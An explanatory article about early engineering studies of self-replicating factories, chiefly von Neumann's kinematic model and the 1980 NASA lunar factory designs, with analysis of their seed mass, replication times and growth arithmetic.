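# Early engineering studies of self-replicating factories and their bootstrapping times

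## What is a self-replicating factory, and how is its growth measured?

A self-replicating factory can produce all, or nearly all, of the equipment needed for a second factory like itself. The second can then do the same, so one factory becomes two, two become four, and capacity grows by doubling. The first set of equipment, which engineers call the seed, has to come from outside.

An industrial economy as a whole already copies itself. Its mines, steelworks, toolmakers and chip plants, together with the people who run them, make everything needed to build more of these facilities. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, similarly describes an industrialised nation as a growing "organism" of people and machines. The engineering question is whether a package small enough to ship could do the same, with machines in place of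 the people. According to the report, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

Some designs build separate copies of the factory, while others expand outward from a centre, like a town. In both cases, growth depends on how fast the equipment can produce its own mass in new working equipment.

### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on the problem of machine self-replication. In a 1948 lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he imagined a machine in a reservoir filled with many floating copies of each kind of part it contained. He concluded that such a machine could assemble an exact copy of itself, and that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough.

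*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes how the machine copies itself by following instructions on a tape. The machine catches a part and tests it to identify it. For example, a girder passes no signal, and an artificial muscle contracts when stimulated. The machine throws back a part it doesn't need and joins one it does need to the parts already in place. It repeats these steps until it has built a duplicate of its body. Then it copies its tape, puts the copy in the duplicate and switches the duplicate on.

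Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its instruction tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Let A be a device that builds any object from instructions, B a device that copies instructions without acting on them, and C a controller that runs A and B in the right order. The tape describes only A + B + C. A follows the tape to build a new A + B + C, B copies the tape, and C attaches the copy to the new machine, which is then a complete replica of the original. Because B copies the tape, the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

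This settles the logic of copying but little else. Von Neumann's colleague Arthur Burks, who edited his lectures for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), named the machine "kinematic" because the model covers movement, contact, joining and cutting but leaves out force and energy. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969), Burks judged the model too remote from chemistry, physics and mechanics to be of much interest in those fields.

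Von Neumann acknowledged in a 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois that by assuming the parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He was thinking of how nature makes such parts out of molecules. For a factory, the omitted work is mining, refining, casting, machining and chip-making, which make up most of what factories do.

The NASA team illustrated the point with an absurd example: a long row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. The neighbour is now identical to the first robot, so in some sense the first has reproduced. But all the difficult work happened in the plant that made the dormant robots. Freitas and Merkle remark that a supply of 99.99%-complete robots might prove expensive unless some earlier manufacturing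 step can work from cheaper inputs.

A machine that is given finished parts has less work to do than one that must make them. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difference by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. They cite an estimate of about a million bits for a purely mathematical machine that von Neumann also designed, which exists on a grid of cells and never has to fetch a part. For a lunar factory that starts from raw soil, they allow up to about a trillion bits, a million times as many, though this is a rough ceiling and nobody has written the program.

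### The 1980 summer study

Von Neumann's interest was mathematical, but NASA took up the subject because working in space was expensive. NASA's introduction to the study estimated that keeping one astronaut in orbit cost about $2 million a year, and astronauts could work outside their spacecraft for only an hour or two a day. Their labour therefore cost something like $10,000 an hour, compared with $10 to $100 for a worker on the ground. Launching finished machinery from Earth was also expensive. Anyone who hoped for large-scale industry in space, for example to build satellites that collect solar power, had good reason to want robots that could work there with local materials.

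In June 1979, a working group at a NASA workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, estimated how much self-replication would speed up manufacturing on the Moon. Its members imagined sending 100 tons of equipment there, at a cost of $1 billion, to make a million tons of solar cells. This would take 6,000 years if the equipment could only make solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also copy itself.

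The arithmetic behind this surprisingly large gap is sound. Making a million tons of cells in six thousand years means making about 167 tons a year. If the equipment instead spent twelve years doubling itself once a year, there would be 4,096 sets, which could make the million tons in about eighteen months. This result depends on the equipment being able to double itself, and no engineering design for that yet existed.

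NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, promoted the idea in a speech in San Francisco that September, and the agency decided to fund a study for the following summer. NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) jointly sponsored the ten-week study, which ran from 23 June to 29 August 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California, with NASA's Ames Research Center as co-host. Eighteen university teachers worked with fifteen NASA engineers. Freitas and Merkle count 65 participants, presumably because they define the term more loosely. The participants were asked to work out what machine intelligence and robotics could do for future space missions. They chose some missions as examples, but nobody assumed that NASA would fly them.

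By Freitas and Merkle's account, the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid self-replication because it was so controversial, until Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then left the space manufacturing team and formed their own. Freitas is not a neutral source, and according to the official record all the teams were in place from the start. If the account is right, a very small team produced the best-known design in this literature, a 100-ton lunar factory, in a few weeks.

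### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the degree to which a factory can supply everything needed to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into matter, energy and information closure. Using one farm to establish a second illustrates the difference between them.

Matter closure means that the factory can obtain and shape all the material in the copy. The farm has it if the farmer saves seed, breeds livestock and cuts timber for the new barn from the farm's own land. Energy closure means that the factory can generate enough power, in the right form, to do the work. The farm has it if its plough horses eat home-grown oats, but not if it runs tractors on purchased diesel. Information closure means that the factory can direct and control every step. The farm has it if the family knows when to sow and how to frame a barn without calling an adviser.

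A factory with complete closure still takes in sunlight and raw soil, but nobody needs to send it any supplies.

Matter closure covers two measures that are easily confused. Materials closure is the share of the required chemical elements that the factory can extract from local raw material. Parts closure is the share of its own components that it can make. Silicon makes up about a fifth of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, according to figures in Freitas and Gilbreath, so a lunar factory would have plenty of the main element in a computer chip. It might still be unable to make the chip, which is much harder than obtaining the silicon.

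Components that the factory cannot make and outsiders must supply are called vitamin parts, after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts and has to get from food. On the farm, they might be sewing needles. The NASA team's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to manufacture but light enough to ship. Outsiders can also supply information. Operators on Earth could steer the lunar machinery by remote control, and it would still multiply, though only with their help.

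A percentage for closure means little without a unit. Chips make up very little of a factory's mass but a larger share of its distinct components, and they may account for most of the difficulty. The number of components also depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Merkle put a modern jet aircraft at more than 200,000 unique parts, while a device that built copies of itself atom by atom would need at most 92, one for each natural element.

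### Four kinds of time

Writers often give a single figure for how fast self-replicating factories would spread, and that figure may refer to any of four things.

- **Replication time** is the time one factory needs to produce its own mass in working copies of its own equipment.
- **Doubling time** is the time in which the total stock of factories, or their output, doubles.
- **Bootstrapping time** runs from the seed's arrival until the system reaches some chosen capacity, with setting up and all the doublings included.
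- **Development time** is the time that people need to design, build and test the first working seed.

Replication time and doubling time are the easiest to confuse because they are equal in the simplest case, where every factory uses all its output to make copies, nothing wears out, and each copy starts work only when it is complete. Take a factory with a replication time of one year. If half its output goes to solar panels for customers, it needs two years to make a copy, so the doubling time is two years. If instead all its output goes to copies and each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the rest of the copy, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time falls to about 0.69 years (the natural logarithm of 2). Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate a case of this kind, in which all the existing factories cooperate on the next one and the stock grows about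 2.7-fold each year instead of twofold.

Development time tends to be overlooked. In his 1979 speech, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Frosch spoke of putting 100 tons of machinery on the Moon and having, after 20 years of machine reproduction, the capacity to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. Those 20 years are a bootstrapping time, and they exclude the decade or so he thought it would take to develop the machinery first.

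### Twenty doublings

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by 1,048,576. A millionfold expansion therefore takes about 20 doublings, whatever the machines are and wherever they stand. At one year per doubling that is 20 years. At one month per doubling it is 20 months, or a little under two years. In general:

bootstrapping time = set-up time + doubling time × log₂(target capacity ÷ seed capacity)

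Because growth time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between final and initial capacity, changing either one has a small effect. Ten times more final capacity, or a seed a tenth of the size, adds only 3.3 doublings. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it multiplies the whole growth period. The factory that sells half its output takes 40 years to expand a millionfold instead of 20. When doublings are very fast, development can take longer than growth. With monthly doublings, Frosch's decade of development would last six times as long as the expansion that followed it.

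Freitas and Gilbreath use the same arithmetic, with two differences. First, they set aside a year for unpacking and setup, so reaching N factories takes T = 1 + log₂ N years, and 20 years allow 19 doublings, or 524,288 factories. (They print the yearly output as 100 log₂ N tons, which must be an error, since they multiply 100 tons by N in their table.) Second, they count in "working years", each paired with two calendar years in the table, so it takes 40 calendar years from the landing to reach that number.

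Such growth cannot continue forever. The team estimated that about three billion seed factories would cover the entire surface of the Moon, a number reached only eleven or twelve doublings after the first million.

Two measures are useful for assessing any design for a self-replicating factory, namely how long the factory takes to make a copy and what share of the copy it makes itself. The time determines how fast the number of factories doubles, and the share determines how much must be supplied from outside, in shipments that have to double as fast as the factories do. Neither measure is very useful without the other. For example, the robot with the fuse can copy itself in seconds but makes none of the copy's parts.

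## What did the 1980 NASA team propose to build on the Moon?

The four-member self-replication team produced two designs for a lunar factory. Georg von Tiesenhausen's factory would build complete copies of itself on nearby sites. Robert Freitas's factory, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), would start as a 100-ton seed and expand outward. The team assumed that both would run without people on site or at the controls, because that was the hardest version of the problem.

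### A factory that builds its neighbours

*Feasibility*, the engineering section of the team's chapter in the NASA report, describes von Tiesenhausen's factory as a chain of plants. A materials plant digs up soil and turns it into sheets, bars and ingots, and a parts plant makes these into components. Some components go to a production plant, which assembles goods for customers. The rest go to a "universal constructor", a term from von Neumann's theory, which assembles another factory. Depots between the plants hold enough stock to keep one plant working while another is under repair.

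The universal constructor has a fixed part, which houses the main control computer, and several mobile machines. The mobile machines carry components to the new site, then build and test the factory there. The parent factory's computer runs the new factory until the new factory's computer is ready, then copies its instructions to that computer and hands over control.

Such growth needs planning, since the factories could run out of room or raw material. In one plan, each factory builds three copies at the same time and then switches to making goods, so there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. In another, each factory builds its three copies one after the other, and there are 326 factories after nine rounds of copying. If every factory kept copying, there would be 512 after nine rounds.

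The team expected this design to need power in the gigawatt range, and one gigawatt is almost 600 times the LMF's nominal requirement. They ruled out a nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy, and assumed a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres. Each factory would also make enough solar equipment to power its own copies. The team estimated the LMF's mass machine by machine, but *Feasibility* has no list of masses for this design.

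### A seed that grows outward

The LMF begins as a disc 120 metres across. A circle has the shortest edge for its area and keeps journeys inside the factory short. The disc has two identical halves, each with a chemical sector, a fabrication sector and an assembly sector. These are much the same stages as in von Tiesenhausen's factory. The LMF could also build a separate seed and send it elsewhere. The team noticed the two designs converging over the summer.

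Before the landing, a spacecraft maps the area from orbit at a resolution of one metre. After the seed lands, repair robots and mining robots emerge and set up a small temporary solar array. They use the main computer to help choose the exact building site. They then place three radio beacons, the minimum for fixing a robot's position, and level the ground.

Five paving robots then make a floor by melting the soil in place. Each robot carries two dish mirrors, 5.4 metres across, and each mirror focuses sunlight on one square metre of ground for about eight and a half hours. The melted soil cools into a slab of glassy basalt 3 centimetres thick. This glass is strong but brittle, so the team preferred many small slabs to one continuous floor, where a crack could spread.

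A floor of this size needs about 10,000 slabs. The team's appendix *LMF Paving Robot Subsystem* calculates that five robots could lay them in a year if the sun shone continuously. Night takes up half of every month on the Moon, so the job would take about two calendar years, or one working year in NASA's growth table.

When enough of the floor is ready, the robots move the main computer to its centre and partly bury it to protect it from radiation and small impacts. They then put up the solar canopy, a light roof of solar cells 3 to 4 metres above the ground, which covers the whole factory and supplies all its electricity. The production sectors go in under the canopy, starting with the chemical plant. The team allowed one working year for all of this, with unpacking and paving going on at the same time.

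### From soil to metal

Two mining robots, both modified front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. They bring it in for processing and carry the waste back to fill the pit behind them. They also grade land, dig cellars and tow broken-down machines. Because the factory grows at its edge, new machinery would eventually shut the loaders out of the interior, so the team left two wedge-shaped corridors open. These are 5 metres wide at the edge of the original seed and widen as the factory grows.

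The factory processes 4,000 tons of soil to make 100 tons of new equipment. The team picked this extraction ratio, 40 tons of soil per ton of finished factory, as a trial value. Aluminium, iron and silicon are so plentiful that far less soil would supply them, but the design also needs some elements that are rare on the Moon.

The chemical plant first sorts the minerals by mixing powdered soil into a liquid and applying a voltage. At the right acidity, the wanted mineral has no net charge and stays in place while the voltage pulls the others away.

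Hydrofluoric acid then reacts with the minerals, which are mostly compounds of silicon, oxygen and metals. The silicon leaves as a gas, silicon tetrafluoride, while aluminium, iron, magnesium, calcium and titanium stay behind as fluoride salts. After further steps separate the salts, sodium removes the fluorine and leaves pure metal. The plant recovers and reuses the sodium.

According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the team chose acid leaching because it seemed to need the least equipment and relatively little energy. The acid eats through ordinary pipes and tanks, so the team suggested special carbon steels, or linings of wax or plastic. The leaching system, one of 13 components in the chemical sector, has 34 units and 111 pipe junctions, each with at least one valve. The team still expected the sector to be fairly easy to automate, since its steps are standard and need little judgement.

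### Four ways to make a part

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* counts about 300 distinct fabrication techniques in industry. The LMF seed uses four: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. Each technique needs its own machines, which a self-replicating factory also has to make, so using few techniques keeps the seed small and quick to copy. A mature factory could add more techniques when it began making goods for customers.

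Most parts are cast in plaster moulds. A casting robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape directly, and molten aluminium then fills the mould. Once the metal hardens, the robot breaks the mould and recycles the plaster. Aluminium is light and strong, and it melts at a low enough temperature for plaster to survive. Iron needs moulds of heat-resistant cement, and basalt needs moulds of iron. Water would boil away in the lunar vacuum, so the plaster work takes place in a chamber of low-pressure gas, probably nitrogen.

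The factory makes thin aluminium sheet by vapour deposition, heating the metal until it evaporates and letting it settle on a plaster form. The sheet goes into mirrors, solar cells and electronics, and a laser slices some of it into wire. The process requires a vacuum, which is expensive to create on Earth but exists naturally on the Moon.

Extrusion draws molten basalt into thread that insulates the wire. The laser also drills, welds and polishes the about one in ten parts that need a better finish than casting can provide. The team included lasers only as an example of one option. Manufacturing experts disagreed over whether electron beams were better, and the team thought ordinary lathes and drills might also work on the Moon.

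The seed had no parts list, so the team could not check that four techniques were enough to make every part. Instead, they assumed a "typical part" of 0.1 kilograms, which gives a million parts for a 100-ton seed, and about 1,000 different kinds of parts. For comparison, they estimated that the average car part weighs about half a kilogram. Chips need a separate plant, which the appendix mentions only briefly.

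### Assembly and control

Automatic carts take finished parts to a warehouse or to fixed assembly robots, which build motors, gearboxes and other units. Four mobile assembly and repair robots then join these units into complete machines wherever the factory needs them. Each of these robots weighs a ton and has a crane, two heavy arms, two precise arms and a wide range of tools.

The central computer directs smaller computers in each sector, which direct the individual machines. The team estimated that a full description of the seed and its site would take about 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), an amount that was difficult to store in 1980 but is easy to store now. A detailed map of the landing area makes up more than a third of this data.

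The robots were a harder problem. *LMF Assembly Sector* reported that General Motors had decided against automating whole-vehicle assembly because it was too complex for the time being. The company's best result was an experimental machine that mounted wheels on cars. Nobody had yet tried to build a robot that could do final assembly of any kind, and automatic assembly of electronics was also well beyond the technology of the day. The team concluded that the mobile robots needed more research before anyone could practically attempt to design or deploy the LMF.

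It was also uncertain whether digging could be automated. The team had adapted a mining scheme by the engineer W. D. Carrier, who doubted that a front loader could work automatically because excavation involves so many variables. The team disagreed in *LMF Mining Robots*, expecting that a program with a skilled bulldozer operator's knowledge could handle most circumstances. They accepted, though, that the robot's vision would need more advanced artificial intelligence than existed at the time.

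### Why 100 tons?

The team chose 100 tons as a round trial value for the seed's mass, partly because they thought NASA could foreseeably land that much on the Moon, since it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry. They also found that some equipment could not shrink much further. David Criswell, a specialist in processing lunar materials, had told them that an acid-leaching plant stops scaling down in proportion at about 1,000 kilograms, and the LMF has two such plants of 1,250 kilograms each. A much lighter seed would need a new design.

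Earlier estimates fell both above and below 100 tons. Freitas had proposed a 433-ton seed for a self-replicating interstellar probe, while a study by the physicist Gerard O'Neill and colleagues had estimated 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a 37-ton lunar installation of this kind. NASA's administrator and the Woods Hole working group had already used the 100-ton figure in 1979. The team also wanted a definite number to make an unfamiliar idea easier to picture.

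Launch capacity and minimum plant size set upper and lower limits on the seed's mass, but they don't determine the figure of 100 tons. Freitas and Merkle, who later repeated most of the team's reasons, describe the mass as an assumption. The team chose the one-year replication time in a similar way.

### What the seed would weigh

With the target fixed, the team estimated how much equipment it would take to make 100 tons of factory in a working year. These are the results from Freitas and Gilbreath, with a few small items combined:

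| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar canopy | 22 | none (supplies power) |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 0.38–11 MW |
| Parts fabrication, without chips | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 kW |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
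| Warehouse, carts and radio beacons | 3 | 16 kW |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **0.47–11.5 MW** |

The nominal design has a mass of 100 tons and needs 1.7 megawatts of power. These totals leave out the chip plant, which would add 3 tons according to the table or 7 according to the fabrication appendix.

Chemical processing and parts fabrication account for almost all the uncertainty in mass. For both, the team compared the mass of other proposed plants with the amount of material they handled, and used the most extreme ratios to set the range. The lowest fabrication figure comes from a general estimate for heavy industry with human workers. At that ratio, 137 kilograms of machinery could make 100 tons of parts a year, more than 700 times its own mass. The team thought the upper end of the range was more suitable.

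The highest power figure is also unrealistic, since it combines the mass of the heaviest chemical plant with the power consumption of a different process that uses much more power. The acid-leaching study that the team cited implies a chemical sector of about 38 to 76 tons, drawing 1.4 to 2.8 megawatts. With that sector and the highest fabrication figure, the whole seed would weigh 106 to 146 tons, which is over 100 tons even without a chip plant.

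In the same appendix, however, the team calculated a much lower figure of about 91 tons of material a year from 2.5 tons of leaching equipment. Both estimates could be right if most of the soil went only through the machines that extract rare elements, but the team did not estimate the mass of those machines separately. The Space Studies Institute's review, by contrast, cites work showing that a lunar chemical plant could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year. At the minimum rate, processing 4,000 tons of soil a year would require a 100-ton plant, as heavy as the entire seed.

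Some rows have a single figure only because the team made a single calculation. For the mining robots, the team assumed a pit 20 kilometres away, a speed of 10 kilometres an hour and robots that spend half their time hauling. The robots can then make one round trip every eight hours, and must bring back 3.7 tons between them each time. A loader has to outweigh its load to avoid tipping over, so the team multiplied by 1.2 to get a total robot mass of 4.4 tons. If the pit were 2 kilometres away, the same method would give 0.44 tons.

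Mirrors make up 70% of the mass of the paving robots because the team assumed they would be made of aluminium one centimetre thick. The team estimated the masses of the repair robots and the central computer using ratios from Project Daedalus, a British design study for an uncrewed starship.

The 22-ton canopy in the table is too small to supply the top of the power range. At midday, about 16 megawatts of sunlight would fall on the canopy, which is 120 metres across. Supplying 1.7 megawatts would require solar cells about 11% efficient, which is reasonable. Supplying 11.5 megawatts would require either 73% efficiency, far beyond any solar cell, or a canopy nearly seven times as large, which would weigh about 150 tons if its mass grew in proportion.

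The range of masses also affects the speed of copying. All the equipment in the table is sized to produce 100 tons a year, regardless of its own mass, so a 63-ton seed would make its own mass in about seven and a half months of working time and a 146-ton seed in about seventeen and a half.

Freitas and Gilbreath described the design as "intended primarily as a proof of principle" and its numbers as "only crude estimates". They still considered feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated", because the estimates were consistent with a 100-ton seed. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons, so this was a lenient test. Freitas and Zachary (1981) went further in a conference paper, writing that existing automation technology made it feasible to design a factory like the LMF. But the LMF depended on mobile assembly robots, and nobody had tried to build robots of that kind, according to the NASA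 team's own appendix.

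## Where did the one-year replication time come from?

The NASA team chose one year as a "strawman", a trial value for others to criticise. Freitas and Gilbreath spend a long paragraph on why the seed should weigh 100 tons, but they cover the replication time in one sentence, explaining only that the team chose it "for reasons similar to the above".

Few of those reasons apply to replication time as well as mass. A rocket's payload and the size of the smallest workable acid plant don't affect how quickly a factory can copy itself. The wish for a definite round number does apply, and perhaps so does the influence of figures already in circulation. If every set of machines made its own mass in aluminium each year, Frosch's 20-year forecast from 1979 would imply 16 or 17 doublings, each taking a little over a year.

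The team then treated the year as a "deadline" and fitted the design to it. They estimated that a factory able to extract all 84 elements in common industrial use would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of those elements are so rare that it would have to process enormous amounts of soil. So they cut the list to 18 elements and worked with an extraction ratio of 40. The relation behind this is simple:

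replication time = extraction ratio ÷ tons of soil processed each year per ton of factory

Freitas's earlier design for a self-replicating interstellar probe had an extraction ratio of 26,800 and a replication time of 500 years, so each ton of its factory processed about 54 tons of raw material a year. Each ton of the LMF would process slightly less, 40 tons a year. The lunar factory copies itself 500 times faster only because it needs much less raw material per ton of factory. A one-year replication time makes sense only for a factory built from a few elements, most of them common.

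### Could the machines keep up?

The team estimated the seed's mass by working out how much equipment would make 100 tons in a year, so that estimate cannot be used to confirm the replication time. The team also checked whether several of the individual machines could work fast enough, which is a more independent test.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* begins with the casting robot, which has to make an assumed million parts of 0.1 kilograms each. An aluminium part of that mass is about 3 centimetres across and covers a thousandth of a square metre. The team assumed the robot could use a tenth of the one-square-metre casting bay, so a batch holds 100 parts. Making a million parts in a year then takes 10,000 batches, or one every 52 minutes, which is about 30 seconds a part.

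The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a pattern ready. The 30 seconds cover only the robot's own work, not the time the plaster takes to set or the metal takes to cool before the robot can break the mould. The design allows for this wait by including 2.6 tons of plaster, enough for a full day's moulds, so about 27 batches can be at different stages at once. The test is also stricter because the typical part is small. With half-kilogram parts, as in a car, the same method gives about 6,000 batches a year, or 87 minutes for each.

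The one-year limit is easier to meet for aluminium sheet. The seed needs about 10,000 square metres of solar cells, mounted on sheet 0.3 millimetres thick. If one bay makes a square metre at a time, a year's sheets would form a stack 3 metres high, so the bay has to deposit 5.7 micrometres of metal a minute. Commercial equipment could already deposit about 50 micrometres a minute.

The laser has to finish one part in ten. The team allowed a metre of cutting for each of these parts, or 100 kilometres a year, which is 11.5 metres an hour. According to the same appendix, a 12-kilowatt industrial laser could weld inch-thick steel at around 40 metres an hour. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that one computer-controlled machine of the day, using conventional cutting tools and performing 20 operations per part, would need 0.94 of a year, leaving about three weeks to spare. They did not think the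 narrow margin mattered, because the factory could have several such machines.

A one-year replication time works out to assembling one part every 31 seconds. If robots join ten parts into a unit, ten units into a larger one and so on, assembly takes 1.1 million operations, with 28 seconds for each. A robot at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory assembled a 17-part car alternator in 162 seconds, or 9.5 seconds a part. However, it repeated a single job at a purpose-built station, while the LMF's robots would have to build every machine in the factory, including themselves.

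The weakness of all these tests is that they measure a machine's pace but ignore its mass. A second casting robot would halve the pace required of the first, so pace alone can hardly ever rule out a one-year replication time. But the factory would then have to copy the second robot too. The replication time depends on how much a ton of machinery can produce in a year, which the team estimated using ratios from other designs that existed only on paper. Their mass range for the chemical sector, 15.3 to 76.4 tons, implies that it processes between 52 and 261 times its own mass in soil every year. The replication time is uncertain mainly because that range is so wide.

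### Is there enough energy?

The nominal seed runs on 1.7 megawatts. Over a year this comes to about 54 million megajoules, or 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory.

This energy budget is plenty for furnace work. Melting a kilogram of soil takes about 1.4 megajoules, based on the lunar rock properties the team used to design the paving robots. Melting the 40 kilograms of soil needed to make each kilogram of factory would therefore use about a tenth of the budget. Vaporising a kilogram of aluminium, the most energy-intensive step in making parts, takes 10 megajoules. Most of the energy goes to the chemical plant.

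The available power also sets a minimum replication time, since a factory with half the power it needs takes twice as long. With acid leaching, the whole factory would need about 1.5 to 3.3 megawatts. On a supply of 1.7 megawatts, making 100 tons of equipment would take between ten and a half months and nearly two years of working time. One year is towards the optimistic end of this range.

### Breakdowns, errors and spare parts

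Freitas and Zachary wrote that a credible design should address reliability and repair. The LMF has repair robots, but the throughput calculations contain no failure rates, and nearly all the machines in them run without a break. The laser, for example, works 8,722 of the year's 8,760 hours.

The mining robots are an exception, because the team left half of the robots' time free for repairs, towing and levelling ground. If every machine in the factory were productive only half the time, the replication time would double to two working years.

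A factory also has to replace worn parts. If a fifth of its output goes to spare parts, it needs 15 months to add 100 tons of new equipment.

Rejected parts would only modestly reduce the time available to make each part. The team describes an automated machining system at Lockheed that made a part correctly in five tries out of six. At that rate, the factory would have to make 1.2 million parts to get a million good ones, and the casting robot would have 44 minutes per part instead of 52.

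Undetected errors are a bigger problem. If one assembly operation in 10,000 went wrong undetected, each new factory would start with about 110 faults and then build the next one. The team assumed that robots would verify every step, but Freitas and Gilbreath call inspection a "most serious gap in current technology". Machines could spot a chipped or misshapen component, but hardly any could test whether a circuit worked.

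Nor do the checks cover the separate chip plant, so they have no bearing on how fast the factory could make its own electronics.

### A working year takes two calendar years

Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table has one column for factories that each build their own copy and another for factories that help one another, which the team called "fast exponential" growth. The last column below is a corrected version of the "fast exponential" column.

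| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each copying alone | Factories cooperating, as printed | Factories cooperating, with a set-up year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 | 4,550 |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 | about 675,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 524,288 | 272,401,372 | about 100 million |

Freitas and Gilbreath do not explain the two-to-one ratio where they introduce the table, but the most likely reason is the lunar night, when the solar canopy supplies no power. The paving robots start work "each lunar dawn". The team also calculated machine speeds assuming a full year of continuous running, and a machine that stops at sunset needs two calendar years to run for that many hours. Repair time is a less convincing explanation because the mining calculation already allows for repairs within the working year.

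The LMF's replication time is therefore two calendar years, and an account that gives it simply as "one year" halves it. The mistake begins in the NASA report. According to the text beside the table, output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", and over four billion tons, roughly the world's industrial output, in 18. But the table counts in working years, so output takes 20 calendar years to reach a million tons. For 18 working years, or 36 calendar years, the table lists 3.7 billion tons.

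A factory that also ran at night could avoid the delay. For von Tiesenhausen's design, the team considered using surplus daytime power to make fuel, such as aluminium and oxygen, and burning it after dark. But running at full power around the clock would require at least twice as much solar equipment, which the factory would also have to copy.

### When factories help each other

In the cooperative case, every existing factory works on the next one. Two factories finish it in half a year, three in a third of a year, and a hundred in under four days. The time needed to reach N factories is therefore a sum of shrinking fractions, which the report prints as:

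T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, this sum is close to ln N + 0.58. The stock therefore grows about 2.72-fold each working year and doubles every 0.69 working years, as with continuous compounding.

The growth rate is right, but the table reaches each number of factories about a year too early. When set-up ends, there is one factory. In the following year it can build one more, and even if each new machine starts helping as soon as it is ready, the total cannot exceed 2.72, but the table shows four. The formula counts the first year as copying time, although the factory is still being set up. Correcting this gives about 4,550 factories after ten working years, instead of the table's 12,367. Cooperation then produces nine times as many factories as simple doubling, rather than 24 times.

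The correction also changes the claim about a million tons a year, which takes 10,000 factories. Reaching that number would take about 29 calendar years if each factory copies itself alone, or about 22 if the factories cooperate.

If all the factories cooperated on one copy at a time, 10,000 of them would have to finish a new 100-ton factory every 53 minutes, which is implausibly fast given that a casting robot spends about that long on one batch of moulds. But the same growth rate is possible if the factories work on many copies at once and each new machine starts as soon as it is installed. This suits the LMF, which expands piece by piece. However, a new machine adds to output only if the rest of the factory grows with it, since another furnace is no use without more metal to melt. On the team's other assumptions, the doubling time would be between 0.69 and one working year, or about 17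 to 24 calendar months.

### Three copies at once, or one after another?

Von Tiesenhausen took a different approach to growth with Wesley Darbro, a colleague at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. *Self-replicating systems* (Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) sets out the mathematics of several kinds of exponential growth and a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate the technology. The programme would last as long as the first ten working years of growth on the Moon.

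Both of von Tiesenhausen's expansion plans run for 9*t*, where *t* is the time one factory needs to build one copy. Each factory makes at most three copies in both plans, but one plan ends with 40 factories and the other with 326.

The smaller number comes from building all three copies at the same time. Each copy gets a third of the factory's capacity, so all three are finished after 3*t*, and there is time for only three generations.

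If the factory builds its copies in sequence, the first is ready after *t* and immediately starts on a copy of its own. Every factory then adds one new factory in each of the three steps after its completion. The number of new factories in any step is therefore the sum of the numbers in the previous three steps. Starting with the original factory, this gives:

1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149

These add up to 326. Every factory works at the same speed in both plans, but in the simultaneous plan the copies stay unfinished for longer and can't build anything until they are done. In the long run, the stock doubles every 1.14*t* with sequential building and every 1.89*t* with simultaneous building. If *t* is one working year, the building order alone can change the doubling time from about 14 months to about 23.

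Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983), in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, reach the opposite ranking. In their example, where each factory builds two copies, simultaneous building leads to 127 factories after six steps and sequential building to 33. Simultaneous building is faster because they let a factory build two copies in the time it takes to build one, which doubles its capacity. They note that this option had little support because it involves large flows of material and complex programming. With equal capacity, each pair would take two steps, and simultaneous building would lead to 15 factories after six steps.

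According to the same paper, a factory should stop at two or three copies because a defective copy becomes more likely each time it copies itself. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen also worried about quality declining down a long line of descent, so they considered limiting the number of generations too, which would end exponential growth. With four copies per factory and three generations after the original, the total stops at 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 after 12 steps, whereas unrestricted doubling would have produced 4,096. They did not estimate a defect rate, so these limits are only examples, but they are the only part of the growth calculations in which manufacturing errors slow growth.

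### Room to grow

Space also limits growth. In a working paper for the summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath summarise, Taneja and Walsh argued that the number of factories packed side by side can grow exponentially only for as many generations as each factory has sides. After that, neighbours surround the older factories and only those at the edge can still build new ones, so the total grows roughly with the square of time.

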